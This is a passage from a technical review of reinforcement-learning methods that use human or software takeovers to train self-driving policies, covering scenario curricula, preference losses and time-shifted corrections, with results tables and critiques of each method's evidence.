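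The potential score also misses the first unexpected failure in a scenario, which is what would make a safety driver take over. If the car predicts a return of 60 and then crashes, all the surprises are negative, so the potential is 0 and the crash doesn't get the scenario into the store. The scenario can score well later, once the car has learned to predict a crash there and then gets through.

When the teacher draws scenarios for training, it gives a weight of 0.7 to learning potential and 0.3 to how long ago the car last practised the scenario. It includes the time since practice because an old score may no longer suit a car that has since improved.

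Abouelazm and colleagues trained a car in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights, using camera images. They tested it on junctions that were not in its training and compared the curriculum with a fixed set of scenarios and with random ones. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum allowed.

| Traffic density | Success, fixed scenarios | Success, random scenarios | Success, curriculum |
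|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 71% | 80% |
| 75% | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| 100% | 16% | 35% | 56% |

The car also learned faster with the curriculum. At full density, it succeeded on 50% of tests after 1 million updates, while a car trained on random scenarios reached 35% after 2 million.

Some of this gain may come from extra practice in heavy traffic rather than the order of the lessons, because late in training the curriculum's scenarios contained more vehicles than the random ones. A comparison with random but equally crowded scenarios would separate the two effects. At full density, the trained car still collided in 44% of tests, at an average speed of about 8 km/h, and the scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists.

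### Letting takeovers choose the lessons

The automatic teacher finds situations that are hard in the simulator, whereas a takeover points to one that was hard on a real road. Takeovers are scarce, however. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 km per disengagement for self-driving cars in the United States, which at 30 km/h means more than 1,500 hours of driving for each example.

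Cao and colleagues had already built simulated training from a single disengagement to try to get more out of such an example. DRARL (disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning) adds a step before the simulation, in which software works out why the driver took over. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for this step: the cause often lies some seconds before the takeover, and some takeovers have nothing to do with the car's driving.

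The method works like this:

1. A neural network learns, from the policy's training history, how other road users usually move. Given a few moments of traffic, it predicts a range of places where each of them could be shortly afterwards.
2. After a takeover, software compares these predictions with the recording. If a road user's real position was very improbable, it marks that moment as unfamiliar.
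3. The first unfamiliar moment for that road user is the start of the "reason", and the takeover is its end. If no road user did anything unfamiliar, the software classes the takeover as casual and discards it.
4. Otherwise, it rebuilds the scene in simulation, starting when the road user responsible first appears, and the policy practises there.

Suppose a cyclist approaches a junction normally, then speeds up at 3 seconds, and the safety driver brakes at 4.5 seconds because of the cyclist's movement in between. For each training drive, the software randomly picks one of two versions of the scene. In one, the cyclist repeats the recorded dash. In the other, a model with some random variation controls the cyclist from 3 seconds onwards, so the dash probably doesn't happen. Practising both should keep the car from braking for every cyclist.

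Step 3 addresses how to tell takeovers that correct the car from those that don't, a problem that HACO and the theory of safe interruption both left open. If the driver took over to let a passenger out, DRARL should discard the case. But its test detects only unfamiliar behaviour by other road users. If the car cuts a corner while everybody around it behaves normally, the software would class the takeover as casual, even though the car made a driving mistake. Zhou and colleagues do say that they consider only disengagements caused by abnormal behaviour of the objects around the car. The software could also mistake a casual takeover for a correction if somebody nearby happened to move oddly just before it.

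Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and sorted the critical ones into four types. They rebuilt typical cases in the CARLA simulator, including 100 in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road. They report that the method accurately identified the reasons for the disengagements, and that the retrained policy handled both the original cases and similar ones without becoming overly cautious. The policy improved in simulated scenes, so this isn't yet evidence of fewer takeovers on the street.

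### Finding hard scenes in driving logs

A developer can use the policy's own mistakes to choose what it practises next, without waiting for takeovers. *FactorDrive* (2026) describes a simple two-stage version. After partly training a policy on all the scenes in its training data, the researchers tested it on those scenes and continued with reinforcement learning only on the ones where it planned badly. This left 6,407 of 20,438 scenes (31.3%) from the nuScenes dataset and 4,910 of 103,288 (4.8%) from the NAVSIM dataset.

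Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, go further and create new hard scenes from the old ones. (This is a different team from the one behind HACO.) The system combines these steps:

1. A policy learns to drive by imitating a large number of expert recordings.
2. Software runs this policy on real driving logs to find scenes where it is prone to fail. According to OpenDriveLab's *WorldEngine* page, nobody has to design these scenes by hand.
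3. A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting rebuilds logged scenes from many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. A computer can then show the scene from positions where the original car never was.
4. A second model generates dangerous behaviour by other road users, such as cutting in.
5. The policy practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning.

On a benchmark built from the nuPlan driving dataset, the extra practice substantially reduced failures in rare, dangerous situations. It helped much more than adding further recordings to step 1, which suggests that the benefit came from the choice of lessons and not just the amount of data. OpenDriveLab reports that the policy still performed well in common scenes, although training only on emergencies could have made ordinary driving worse.

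The researchers also applied the method to a production driving system, where it reduced simulated collisions and measurably improved results in road tests. According to the newsletter kashyap7x, the road tests covered 200 km. That is enough to show that the policy can drive outside the simulator, but it is less than half a percent of the 47,000 km that Zhou and colleagues cite between disengagements. A test that short can hardly measure how the car copes with rare events, which are the reason for using the method.

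### When the simulator is wrong

All these driving curricula rely on simulated practice, and errors in the simulation can do more damage here than in ordinary training. A curriculum that favours difficult scenes may select scenes that the simulator gets wrong more often than random selection would. For example, if the simulated drivers never give way at a certain kind of junction, the junction will look hard and the car will practise it repeatedly. The car may then learn to wait for a gap when a real driver would have let it in.

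If every road user in DRARL repeats its recorded movements, none of them will react when the car drives differently, but if they all react, the dangerous behaviour may never occur. Zhou and colleagues therefore let only the road users in the "reason" react, and replay everyone else. However, if the retrained car brakes a second earlier than in the recording, a replayed car behind it will carry on and hit it. The policy could learn that braking early is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues expect more realistic models of other drivers to improve the results.

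World Engine starts from reconstructed real scenes, which should reduce the visual gap. But a model generates the cutting-in and other dangerous behaviour, and there are few real examples to check that behaviour against.

### Replaying takeovers more often

Prioritised replay is a borderline case of curriculum shaping. Wasif and colleagues use it in their system, RAIL, which gives each stored step i a priority p_i that combines the error in its estimated value, a risk score and a flag for human takeovers. Takeover steps have the highest priority, followed by near misses. The probability of drawing step i for training is proportional to p_i raised to some power. Wu and colleagues, who developed Hug-DRL, have also proposed replay that favours human-guided experience.

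Suppose the store holds 900 ordinary steps with priority 1 and 100 takeover steps with priority 9. If the power is 1, takeovers make up half of each training batch instead of a tenth. But Wasif and colleagues weight the steps to correct for this uneven sampling. With a full correction, each takeover step would count for a ninth as much as an ordinary one, which would return the takeovers' total influence to a tenth. The remaining emphasis depends on the strength of the correction, which they don't specify. They also never tested RAIL without the prioritised replay, so the replay's contribution to the 85% success rate is unknown.

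The best evidence that giving takeovers extra weight helps with driving is indirect. Li and colleagues credit the extra weight for Intervention Weighted Regression outperforming HG-DAgger in MetaDrive, but it isn't the only difference between the two methods.

All this could count as a curriculum if the term covers any choice of training examples. It doesn't quite meet the narrower definition, because replay can only go over what the car and the person did last time, and can't send the car back to the roundabout to try something new. *FactorDrive* does meet it, since its policy tries out new plans in the scenes that the researchers selected.

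### Whether HACO and HAIM-DRL have a curriculum

Wasif and colleagues list "curriculum shaping" among the achievements of earlier human-in-the-loop frameworks. They cite two works for the whole list, HACO and HAIM-DRL, but neither includes a way to choose what the car practises next.

HACO trains on 50 maps, and its published algorithm has no step that ranks them or picks one according to the car's progress. HAIM-DRL selects a scenario at random at the start of each drive. Huang and colleagues compare training to a driving school with stages, but their algorithm has no stages and penalises both takeovers and traffic disturbance from the start.

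Both papers claim that takeovers keep the car out of states it doesn't need to visit. Any guardian who takes over narrows the car's experience in this way, even without planning what the car should practise.

Li and colleagues say that HACO adjusts the level of automation as the car learns. This could count as curriculum shaping, because a person who takes over less often leaves the car to handle more of each drive. A supervisor could do this deliberately, such as by taking over at every roundabout until the car had mastered bends. But neither paper reports asking a supervisor to do so, and HACO is trained to reduce takeovers in all situations at once.

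Researchers could give either method a real curriculum without changing its formulas, by choosing each day's maps from the kinds of road where the supervisor had to take over the day before.

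## Takeovers as preferences, and corrections moved earlier

Extra practice at roundabouts helps only if the training rule correctly uses what the person did there. One option is to treat a takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the car proposed in that situation. This preference only ranks the two actions, whereas PVP gives them fixed scores of +1 and −1.

The ranking still applies to a single moment, and people often act after the car has started to go wrong. Some researchers therefore extend the correction to places the car would have reached if nobody had taken over. Others move it back to the seconds before the takeover.

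### A loss that compares two actions

Cai and colleagues use a preference loss in Predictive Preference Learning, a different method from their AIM gate. If the person chose a_h in state s and rejected the car's a_n, training minimises

−log σ( β · log π(a_h | s) − β · log π(a_n | s) ).

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to choose the person's action relative to the rejected one. The formula comes from Contrastive Preference Optimization, a method for tuning language models to translate.

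In the parked-van example, the person steers −0.40 and the car proposes +0.15. Suppose the policy is three times as likely to choose +0.15 as −0.40. With β = 1, the loss is 1.39, and it falls to 0.29 if training reverses the ratio. With β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the same reversal lowers the loss only from 0.75 to 0.64.

This loss improves on HG-DAgger's squared error by specifically lowering the probability of the rejected +0.15. It also improves on PVP's labels by having no effect when the car's action already matches the person's, because the two terms then cancel.

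But the loss depends only on the ratio. If training cuts the probability of the person's action to a tenth and that of the rejected action to a hundredth, the loss falls, even though the policy is now less likely to do what the person did and more likely to do something other than either action. Cai and colleagues therefore add an ordinary copying loss, −log π(a_h | s), which keeps the policy close to the demonstrations.

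### Predictive Preference Learning: copying one correction forwards

A person who can see the car's predicted path may take over well before any danger. That is good for safety, but the recordings then contain few of the dangerous states that the car might reach when it drives alone. Predictive Preference Learning fills this gap with predicted states:

1. Once a second, software predicts where the car will be over the next H = 10 steps if it keeps repeating its proposed action. The person sees this path on the screen.
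2. The person either lets the car drive for the next ten steps or takes over.
3. At each step of a takeover, the computer stores the person's action as an example to copy.
4. At the same step, it predicts the next L states that the car would reach by repeating its own proposal a_n. It stores the preference "a_h rather than a_n" for the current state and for each of the L predicted ones.
5. Training minimises the sum of the copying loss and the preference loss.

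With L = 4, a ten-step takeover yields ten examples to copy and 50 preferences. This method spreads information from a takeover to later steps that never happened, whereas HACO and PVP use a value function to spread it to earlier steps.

The person never gave an opinion about those later steps. The method assumes that the same correction would still be better there, which becomes less likely the further ahead the step is. Suppose a car covers one metre per step and is drifting right towards a traffic cone six metres ahead. Beyond the cone, the road bends gently to the right. The car would steer +0.15, but the person steers −0.40.

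| Predicted step | Where the car would be | Better of the two actions | Copied preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (takeover) | Cone 6 m ahead | −0.40 | Correct |
| 2 | Cone 4 m ahead | −0.40 | Correct |
| 4 | Cone 2 m ahead | −0.40 | Correct |
| 10 | Cone 4 m behind, road bends right | +0.15 | Wrong |

If a predictor models only the car's own motion, its predicted path continues through the cone. At step 10, +0.15 follows the bend and −0.40 steers into the oncoming lane, yet the computer stores the same preference as at step 2. The car would learn this mistaken preference with L = 10, but with L = 1 it would learn nothing about the last few metres before the cone.

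### Why L can be too short or too long

Cai and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the person. Three errors determine it:

- ε, the optimisation error, is how much higher the policy's preference loss is than the person's own policy would achieve.
- δ_pref, the label error, is how far the stored pairs differ from the ones the person and the car would produce if both chose an action in the predicted state itself.
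- δ_dist, the state gap, is how far the states in the preference data differ from those the car visits when it drives alone.

With J for the expected total reward, the bound is

J(person) − J(car) ≤ U / (1 − γ) · ( √[ (ε + 4(βM + log 2) · δ_pref) / (2β) + βM² / 8 ] + 2 · δ_dist ).

U is the largest difference in value between two actions in the same state, and M is the largest difference between their log probabilities. A larger L reduces δ_dist by bringing more of the car's likely future into the data, but increases δ_pref by copying the correction to places where it fits less well.

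In MetaDrive, success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. The best value corresponds to 0.4 seconds. With L between 3 and 5, the car did better after 10,000 steps than PVP's car did after 15,000.

The bound explains this pattern but guarantees little. No policy can fall short by more than U / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the large bracket is below 1. The bracket is already about 1 with β = 0.1, M = 1, no optimisation error and the other two errors at just 0.05. If M reaches 9, meaning that one action is about 8,000 times as likely as another, the term βM² / 8 alone exceeds 1. M can easily be that large for a policy that is confident about its steering.

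### Results with simulated experts

In one set of MetaDrive experiments, a trained policy took the place of the human expert. It took over when the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow. Every method that learned from the expert's interventions used this rule, so differences in their results come mainly from what they learned from the takeovers.

| Method | Steps the expert drove | Total steps | Test success |
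|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 1,200 | 6,000 | 80% |
| PVP | 2,500 | 10,000 | 56% |
| HACO | 2,600 | 10,000 | 36% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 2,700 | 10,000 | 33% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 3,900 | 10,000 | 11% |

The expert succeeded on 83% of drives, so the car almost matched it. When a simulated robot arm wiped a table, the method reached 80% with 200 expert steps, while PVP reached 58% with 2,300. On the harder task of fitting a metal ring over a peg, the method reached 51% and PVP 35%, with almost the same amount of expert help.

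Cai and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method, again with the software expert and 10,000 steps in MetaDrive.

| Training rule | Test success |
|---|---|
| Copying and preferences | 81% |
| Copying only | 42% |
| Preferences only | 4% |
| Correction copied as an example at predicted states | 36% |
| Preferences with a random action as the rejected one | 38% |

In the row with 36%, the car learned to imitate the person's −0.40 in the predicted states, and it did slightly worse than a car that ignored those states. The comparison matters because −0.40 may not be the right steering two metres further on, but it is more likely to be better than +0.15 there. The comparison also has to use the action the car actually proposed, since replacing it with a random one removed the benefit.

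The choice of preference loss also matters. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which measures the ratio against an already trained reference policy, did about as well (80%). Two other losses, IPO and SLiC-HF, reached only 35% and 32%.

Only a simulator can be run forward to find out where the car will end up, so Cai and colleagues tried predicting the car's motion with a simple formula that treats all other traffic as stationary. The success rate fell only from 81% to 78%. In MetaDrive, the method also still outperformed the others with random errors of up to 25% in the predicted states.

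### Results with people

Five students with driving licences and gaming experience then supervised the car with a gamepad. They practised until they had completed ten successful drives in a row.

| Method | Steps the person drove | Total steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 10,000 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 10,000 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 10,000 | 45% |
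| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 10,000 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 10,000 | 11% |

The person succeeded 95% of the time when driving alone, so the car stayed further behind its teacher than in the simulated experiments, even with more steps. PVP had reached 86% in Peng and colleagues' study, but with four times as much training. The comparison therefore favours methods that learn quickly, and it does not show whether the gap would remain after 40,000 steps.

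Predictive Preference Learning also assumes that the person always knows and performs the right correction. Cai and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on physical robots.

### TakeAD: preferences from a software expert

The car in those experiments receives a few hundred numbers as input. Other teams have applied takeovers to much larger models that drive from camera images and have already been trained on many hours of recordings. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses software to take over. The software, PDM-Lite, is a rule-based expert with access to the position of everything in the CARLA simulator. It runs alongside the policy and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering command differs from the policy's by more than 0.2.

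The policy chooses from 4,096 possible paths and a short list of control settings, so each option has a probability. It first learns to imitate the expert's takeovers, as in DAgger. It is then trained with a preference loss that treats the expert's choice as preferred and the policy's current most probable option as rejected. Liu and colleagues adjust the loss so that it reaches zero once the expert's choice is the most probable option.

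After one round of takeovers, the results on 220 Bench2Drive routes were:

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| Copying only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Preferences only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| Copying, then preferences | 65.9 | 34.9% |

Training on preferences alone raised success, defined as finishing on time without a violation, more than copying alone did, but the driving scores were almost equal. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that copying makes good actions more likely but fails to suppress bad ones.

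Repeated rounds raised the policy's driving score to 71.4 and its success rate to 40.8%, with no further gain after the fourth round. On the same routes, the expert had a driving score of 96.3 and a success rate of 83.5%. Part of the remaining gap arises because the policy detects traffic lights but not whether they are red or green. It also tends to stay put after stopping, so the car relies on a written rule that applies the throttle after 2.5 seconds without movement.

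### CoReVLA: preferences from people in a virtual car

In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) recorded human drivers taking over from a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces driving decisions. They tested the model in a simulator, and when it crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scene with a person in a virtual-reality headset who could take over. Each recording contains the images, the model's behaviour, the person's controls and where the person was looking.

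Training then used DPO, with the human's behaviour preferred to the model's. The printed loss applies σ twice, presumably by mistake, since this would keep the loss above 0.31 however well the model ranked the two actions.

One replayed scene shows what such data can contain. A pedestrian steps out from behind roadside bushes. The model had seen a clear road and accelerated, but the human driver slowed down as soon as the bushes blocked the view. After training, the model also slowed down in a different test scene where a stationary vehicle hid a pedestrian. The person had therefore corrected the model before any danger was visible. (A driver in a scene where the car has just crashed may be more watchful than an ordinary safety driver.)

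The driving score rose from 53.3 to 72.2 and the success rate from 20% to 50%, but Fang and colleagues measured both on Dev10, a small part of Bench2Drive. If Dev10 has ten routes, as its name suggests, the number of successful routes rose from two to five. They also claim to beat the best earlier method by almost eight points, but that method's score doesn't come from Dev10, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

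### Learning from Mistakes: words for the second before

TakeAD and CoReVLA both compare actions from the takeover onwards. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Mistakes* that this leaves the car with too little safety margin, because it learns how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it. They wanted to train the car on the second before the takeover as well, but the expert wasn't driving then, so the recording contains no correct action to learn from.

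Their solution uses language. They started from SimLingo, a model that writes a short statement of what it will do and why, then plans a path to match. For the second before a takeover, they wrote the statement the model should have produced, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The training loss is

L = L_words + (1 − m) · L_action,

where m is 1 before the takeover and 0 otherwise. Before the takeover, the model therefore learns only the words. Because SimLingo had already learned to match its driving to its words, better words should lead to earlier braking.

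PDM-Lite again provided the takeovers in CARLA. It took control for 2.5 seconds when the model failed to slow down behind another car, was about to crash or got stuck in dense traffic. Each of three rounds produced about 40,000 samples from takeovers and 10,000 from the seconds before them.

In a further training stage, software rebuilds two seconds of the scene, tries eight of the model's possible outputs and rewards those that stay close to the expert's path without a collision. The other road users repeat their recorded movements.

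The table shows results after a single round, with one part added at a time. Time to collision is the distance to a road user ahead divided by the car's closing speed, averaged over all such encounters.

| Training | Driving score | Success | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Takeovers | 86.2 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| + more urgent wording | 86.7 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
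| + the second before | 87.3 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| + practice in rebuilt scenes | 87.8 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |

Ordinary takeover data produced nearly all of the gain in success. Training on the second before each takeover added almost half a second of margin but hardly changed how many routes the car completed. The average margin of about eight seconds includes many harmless encounters, so it could improve without any change in the closest calls.

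After three rounds, the driving score was 89.7 and success was 73.7%. The margin had stopped growing after the first round. Gao and colleagues suspect it stopped because the expert has information that the model's single front camera can't capture. This limits any attempt to move a correction earlier, because a warning about a hidden pedestrian is useful only if the camera image shows some sign of danger.

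The three studies started from different models, so their gains don't rank the methods.

| Study | Who took over | Where | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Software | CARLA | 61.8 → 71.4 | 25.4% → 40.8% |
| Fang and colleagues | People | Virtual-reality simulator | 53.3 → 72.2 | 20% → 50% |
| Gao and colleagues | Software | CARLA | 84.8 → 89.7 | 64.8% → 73.7% |

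None of the takeovers happened on a road. The software experts also react almost instantly and know the full state of the scene, so their corrections lack the delay that makes human takeovers hard to learn from.

### Bi and colleagues: filling in the delay

In an earlier paper, *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) dealt with that delay by interpolating the expert's interventions back in time. They objected that existing methods ignored the expert's reaction time and learned only short-term behaviour.

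In the example of the parked van, the simplest interpolation would draw a straight line from the car's 0.00 at step 1 to the person's −0.40 at step 3, replacing the drift at step 2 with −0.20. Expert Intervention Learning marks step 2 as bad but doesn't specify what the car should have done. Interpolation gives a specific action for that step, although neither the car nor the person actually took it.

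Bi and colleagues also split the policy in two. One part predicts a sub-goal, a state to reach in the near future, and the other chooses actions to get there. A sub-goal depends less on exactly when the person reacted. They report that this combination trained faster and ended up performing better than learning from ordinary demonstrations.

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar remedy, which is to interpolate the car's path around the takeover and train on the smoother result.

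Interpolation assumes that an earlier correction would have made sense. If a child runs into the road at step 3, there was no reason to steer left at step 2, and training the car to do so teaches it to swerve when the road is clear. The assumption also fails when the takeover was unnecessary, because the original action needed no correction.

### Takeovers from production cars

Ren and colleagues therefore treat an earlier correction as one candidate among many. Their takeovers came from drivers or safety testers supervising the driving model, which was already running in production vehicles on real roads in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The vehicle saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. Most of the raw takeovers involved navigation (36%), lane changes (34%) or obstacles (22%). After filtering, 11,162 segments remained.

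Ten times a second, the model plans 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it rates highest. If a takeover occurs within those six seconds, the recorded path combines the car's own driving with the person's late correction. Direct imitation would train the model to repeat both. To find a better target, Ren and colleagues shift the correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. If p(t) is the car's recorded position t seconds from now and Δ is the shift, the new path is

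p(t + Δ) − p(Δ).

The subtraction makes the shifted path start from the car's present position. Suppose the person takes over in three seconds and steers the car two metres to the left. The numbers below are the car's distance to the left, in metres.

| Seconds from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shifted by 2 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

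If the car reaches an obstacle after four seconds, it will have moved only one metre aside on the recorded path, but two metres on the shifted path.

A shifted path can leave the drivable area, as some of the earlier turns did on a sharply curved ramp. Ren and colleagues discard a shifted path if its starting speed or heading differs too much from the car's current one. They also add the model's own 32 plans and three randomly stretched versions of each. Together with the recorded path and the five shifts, that makes 134 candidates.

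### Scoring the candidates and replacing only some targets

A second neural network scores the candidates from what the car's sensors have picked up at that moment. It learns from two losses. One teaches it to favour the candidate closest to the recorded path, but with only a tenth of the usual weight if a takeover follows within six seconds. The other applies only in those six seconds, and minimises

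log(1 + e^(s_rec − s_alt)),

where s_rec is the score of the recorded path and s_alt is a kind of average score of the alternatives. This lowers the recorded path's score relative to the others.

This loss doesn't use pairs. A paired loss like TakeAD's would treat the recorded path as the better option because it contains the human's correction, but Ren and colleagues treat that path as suspect because the correction came late. They also avoid labelling the model's individual plans good or bad, since the car never carried them out in full.

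The best candidate replaces the recorded path only if a takeover follows within six seconds and the candidate's score is higher by more than 0.1. In about two thirds of these cases, the recorded path stays. Training on the resulting targets then changes only the parts of the driving model that plan and choose paths. The scorer isn't needed once the car is on the road.

Ren and colleagues tested the result in simulation, on scenes reconstructed from takeovers kept out of training. A drive succeeded if the planned path was valid and the car hit no road user, obstacle or kerb. The overall figures cover 587 scenes.

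| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Deployed model | 70.87% |
| Targets refined by hand-written costs | 71.89% |
| Direct imitation of the recordings | 75.30% |
| Training the planner directly on the scorer's ratings | 77.34% |
| Selective replacement of targets | 81.60% |

The deployed model passed 416 scenes, direct imitation 442 and the full method 479. The largest gain was in left turns across oncoming traffic, where success rose from 43% to 72%. When another vehicle cut in, direct imitation did slightly worse than the deployed model (85% against 87%), while the full method reached 93%. Direct imitation's lower score fits the worry that late reactions make poor examples, though the difference is only about five scenes.

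The deployed model passed 71% of scenes in which a person had taken over. Many of those takeovers may not have been needed to prevent a collision, or the reconstruction may have missed what worried the driver.

### Which parts of the method matter

The ablations cover slightly different sets of 594 and 591 valid scenes, so the full method's score varies a little.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| *594 scenes* | |
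| Full method: five shifts, three random variants per plan | 81.48% |
| One shift (0.5 s) | 75.25% |
| Three shifts (up to 1.5 s) | 75.93% |
| Five shifts, no random variants | 73.23% |
| Five shifts, five random variants per plan | 78.62% |
| *591 scenes* | |
| Full method | 81.39% |
| Scorer trained only to match recorded paths | 77.16% |
| Scorer trained with paired preferences as well | 76.31% |
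| Replacement whenever a candidate scores higher | 79.36% |

Shifting corrections earlier is not enough by itself. With all five shifts but no random variants of the model's plans, success was 73%, little better than the deployed model and below the 75% from direct imitation. The scorer seems to need good alternatives when an earlier correction doesn't fit.

Increasing the number of shifts from one to three added less than a percentage point, while increasing it from three to five added more than five. This suggests that the corrections moved by 2 or 2.5 seconds account for much of the gain, although Ren and colleagues attribute it to a wider choice of timings. They don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, and the drop when they added more random variants suggests that some of these differences could be chance.

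Paired preferences made the scorer slightly worse than no preferences. This is compatible with TakeAD, where the preferred action came from software that reacts at once. It suggests that preferring the person's driving to the car's is a poor rule for recordings in which the person reacted late. Replacing fewer targets also helped, as the version that replaced 78% of them passed fewer scenes than the one that replaced 34%.

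The main weakness is that the surrounding traffic in the test scenes repeated its recorded movements and did not respond to the car. As in DRARL's rebuilt scenes, a replayed vehicle may hit a car that brakes earlier than the one in the log, which would unfairly count against the new model. Replay can also unfairly help the new model. If an oncoming driver slowed down in the recording because the original car had edged into the junction, that driver slows down in the replay anyway, and the new model gets a gap it might not get on the road.

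Ren and colleagues report results only from a simulator, although both the model and the takeovers came from real driving. The method improved most on left turns across traffic, which depend heavily on how other drivers respond. A fleet trial could settle whether the improvement is real by counting takeovers per kilometre before and after the update.

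## What "reactive" means, and which methods it fits

Late corrections are one reason to call learning from takeovers reactive, but the word can mean other things too. Wasif and colleagues make the criticism in their January 2026 paper on RAIL, a system of their own. They call human-in-the-loop learning "largely reactive and fragmented", and say most systems treat a takeover as "an ad hoc event rather than a structured signal to improve the policy". They don't define "reactive". Their argument seems to run like this:

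1. In most systems, human input is a response to something the car has already done.
2. These systems make poor use of takeovers, and of near misses in which nobody took over.
3. Software that detects danger usually doesn't adjust the car's driving to match the level of danger.
4. A car therefore needs software that measures risk as it drives, changes its actions accordingly and learns from both takeovers and near misses.

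The last step describes RAIL. Wasif and colleagues cite HG-DAgger, HACO and the blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on Atari games to support the complaint about ad hoc events, but the complaint is wrong about all three. HG-DAgger adds each takeover to its training data, and HACO uses it to change the values of actions. Saunders and colleagues penalised the learner for each blocked action and also trained a network to do the blocking, which then protected other learners. In Pong, this network stopped every catastrophe, even those attempted by a learner they had previously rewarded for causing them.

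The word "reactive" is harder to judge, because it could mean any of these:

- The person acts only once there are signs of danger.
- The car learns only about the situation in which the takeover happened.
- The takeover comes some time after the mistake, so the learner may blame the wrong action.
- Nothing in the car estimates the risk before the person takes over.

### The person waits for danger

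Li and colleagues write that HACO lets the human take over "in a proactive manner", meaning that the person starts the takeover without being asked. The person can still wait for signs of danger before doing so. Their supervisor took over when a dangerous situation was about to happen, and Huang and colleagues describe their own supervisor in much the same way. Both teams contrast this with "passive" involvement, in which people rate recorded drives or advise on which actions are good.

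This waiting matters more for some dangers than for others. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just beforehand can prevent it. In Pong, a player can keep the paddle out of a forbidden zone by moving away at the last moment. But a player often can't avoid losing a point at the last moment, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues tested only locally avoidable catastrophes, and slowed the games down so the person had time to react. They note that driving has both kinds of catastrophe.

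This form of the criticism applies more to the supervisor's instructions than to the learning rule. In the Proxy Value Propagation experiments, participants were to step in whenever they would have driven differently, even if they saw no danger. HACO's formulas also allow this, and Li and colleagues mention correcting "trivial behaviors" as well as danger. Stepping in for these additional reasons means that the human drives more.

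### The car learns about only one situation

Cai and colleagues make this criticism themselves, pointing out that HG-DAgger trains the policy only on states where the person intervened. The car may then repeat its mistake a few steps later, and the person has to correct it again.

Taken literally, the criticism fits none of these methods, because training a neural network on one state also changes what it does in similar states. But the states that led to the takeover may not be similar to the one it was trained on. For example, a car that has learned to swerve when it is two metres behind a van may still approach the van too fast.

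Learned values handle this better. HACO and HAIM-DRL pass the penalty for a takeover back to the actions that preceded it. Proxy Value Propagation, by Peng and colleagues, passes back only the +1 given to the human's actions, not the −1 given to the car's.

### The signal arrives late

A supervisor who immediately objects to a mistake still needs time to move. If a car acts ten times a second and makes a mistake at step 20, a person who takes over 0.8 seconds later does so at step 28.

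- RLIF penalises step 27, which is seven steps too late.
- Expert Intervention Learning, with a window of 15 steps, marks steps 13 to 27 as bad. That includes the mistake, but also seven steps before it.
- HACO applies its cost at step 28. With γ at 0.99, about 92% of the cost reaches step 20, and the steps in between receive slightly more.

HACO's cosine cost is lower if the car is already correcting itself when the human takes over, but it doesn't identify the step where the mistake happened.

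The timing of a takeover is also evidence about what the person thinks. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a method that builds two sets of comparisons from each correction of a robot. One set compares the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced, as Cai and colleagues do. The other compares the robot's behaviour at different moments before the correction, to capture why the person stepped in when they did. The researchers train a value function on both sets and test it partly by using it to forecast corrections.

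### Nothing in the car estimates risk

Agent gates are an exception, since they are designed to request help before something goes wrong. The framework by Shi and colleagues is another, because it predicts the probability that a takeover is due and blends its controls accordingly. Its performance dropped significantly when it had at most 1,500 frames of human driving to learn from, and Shi and colleagues suspect that poor predictions of this probability were the cause.

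HACO is less clear-cut. Its intervention value is a kind of risk estimate, but HACO uses it only to train the policy, so the car doesn't check it before acting once training is over. Ren and colleagues' updated model also drives without the scorer they trained.

### Where the criticism fits

In the table, "yes" means that the criticism fits. The last column concerns the car while it is driving, not calculations during training.

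| Framework | Person waits for danger | Lesson stays at the takeover | Signal arrives late | No risk estimate while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared steering | No | Usually no lesson | No takeover to time | Mostly |
| HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| HACO, HAIM-DRL | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
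| RLIF | Depends on the person | No | Partly | Yes |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Not as tested | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned blocker (Atari) | Yes | No | No, slowed game | No |
| Agent gates such as ThriftyDAgger | No, software calls | Mostly | Partly | No |
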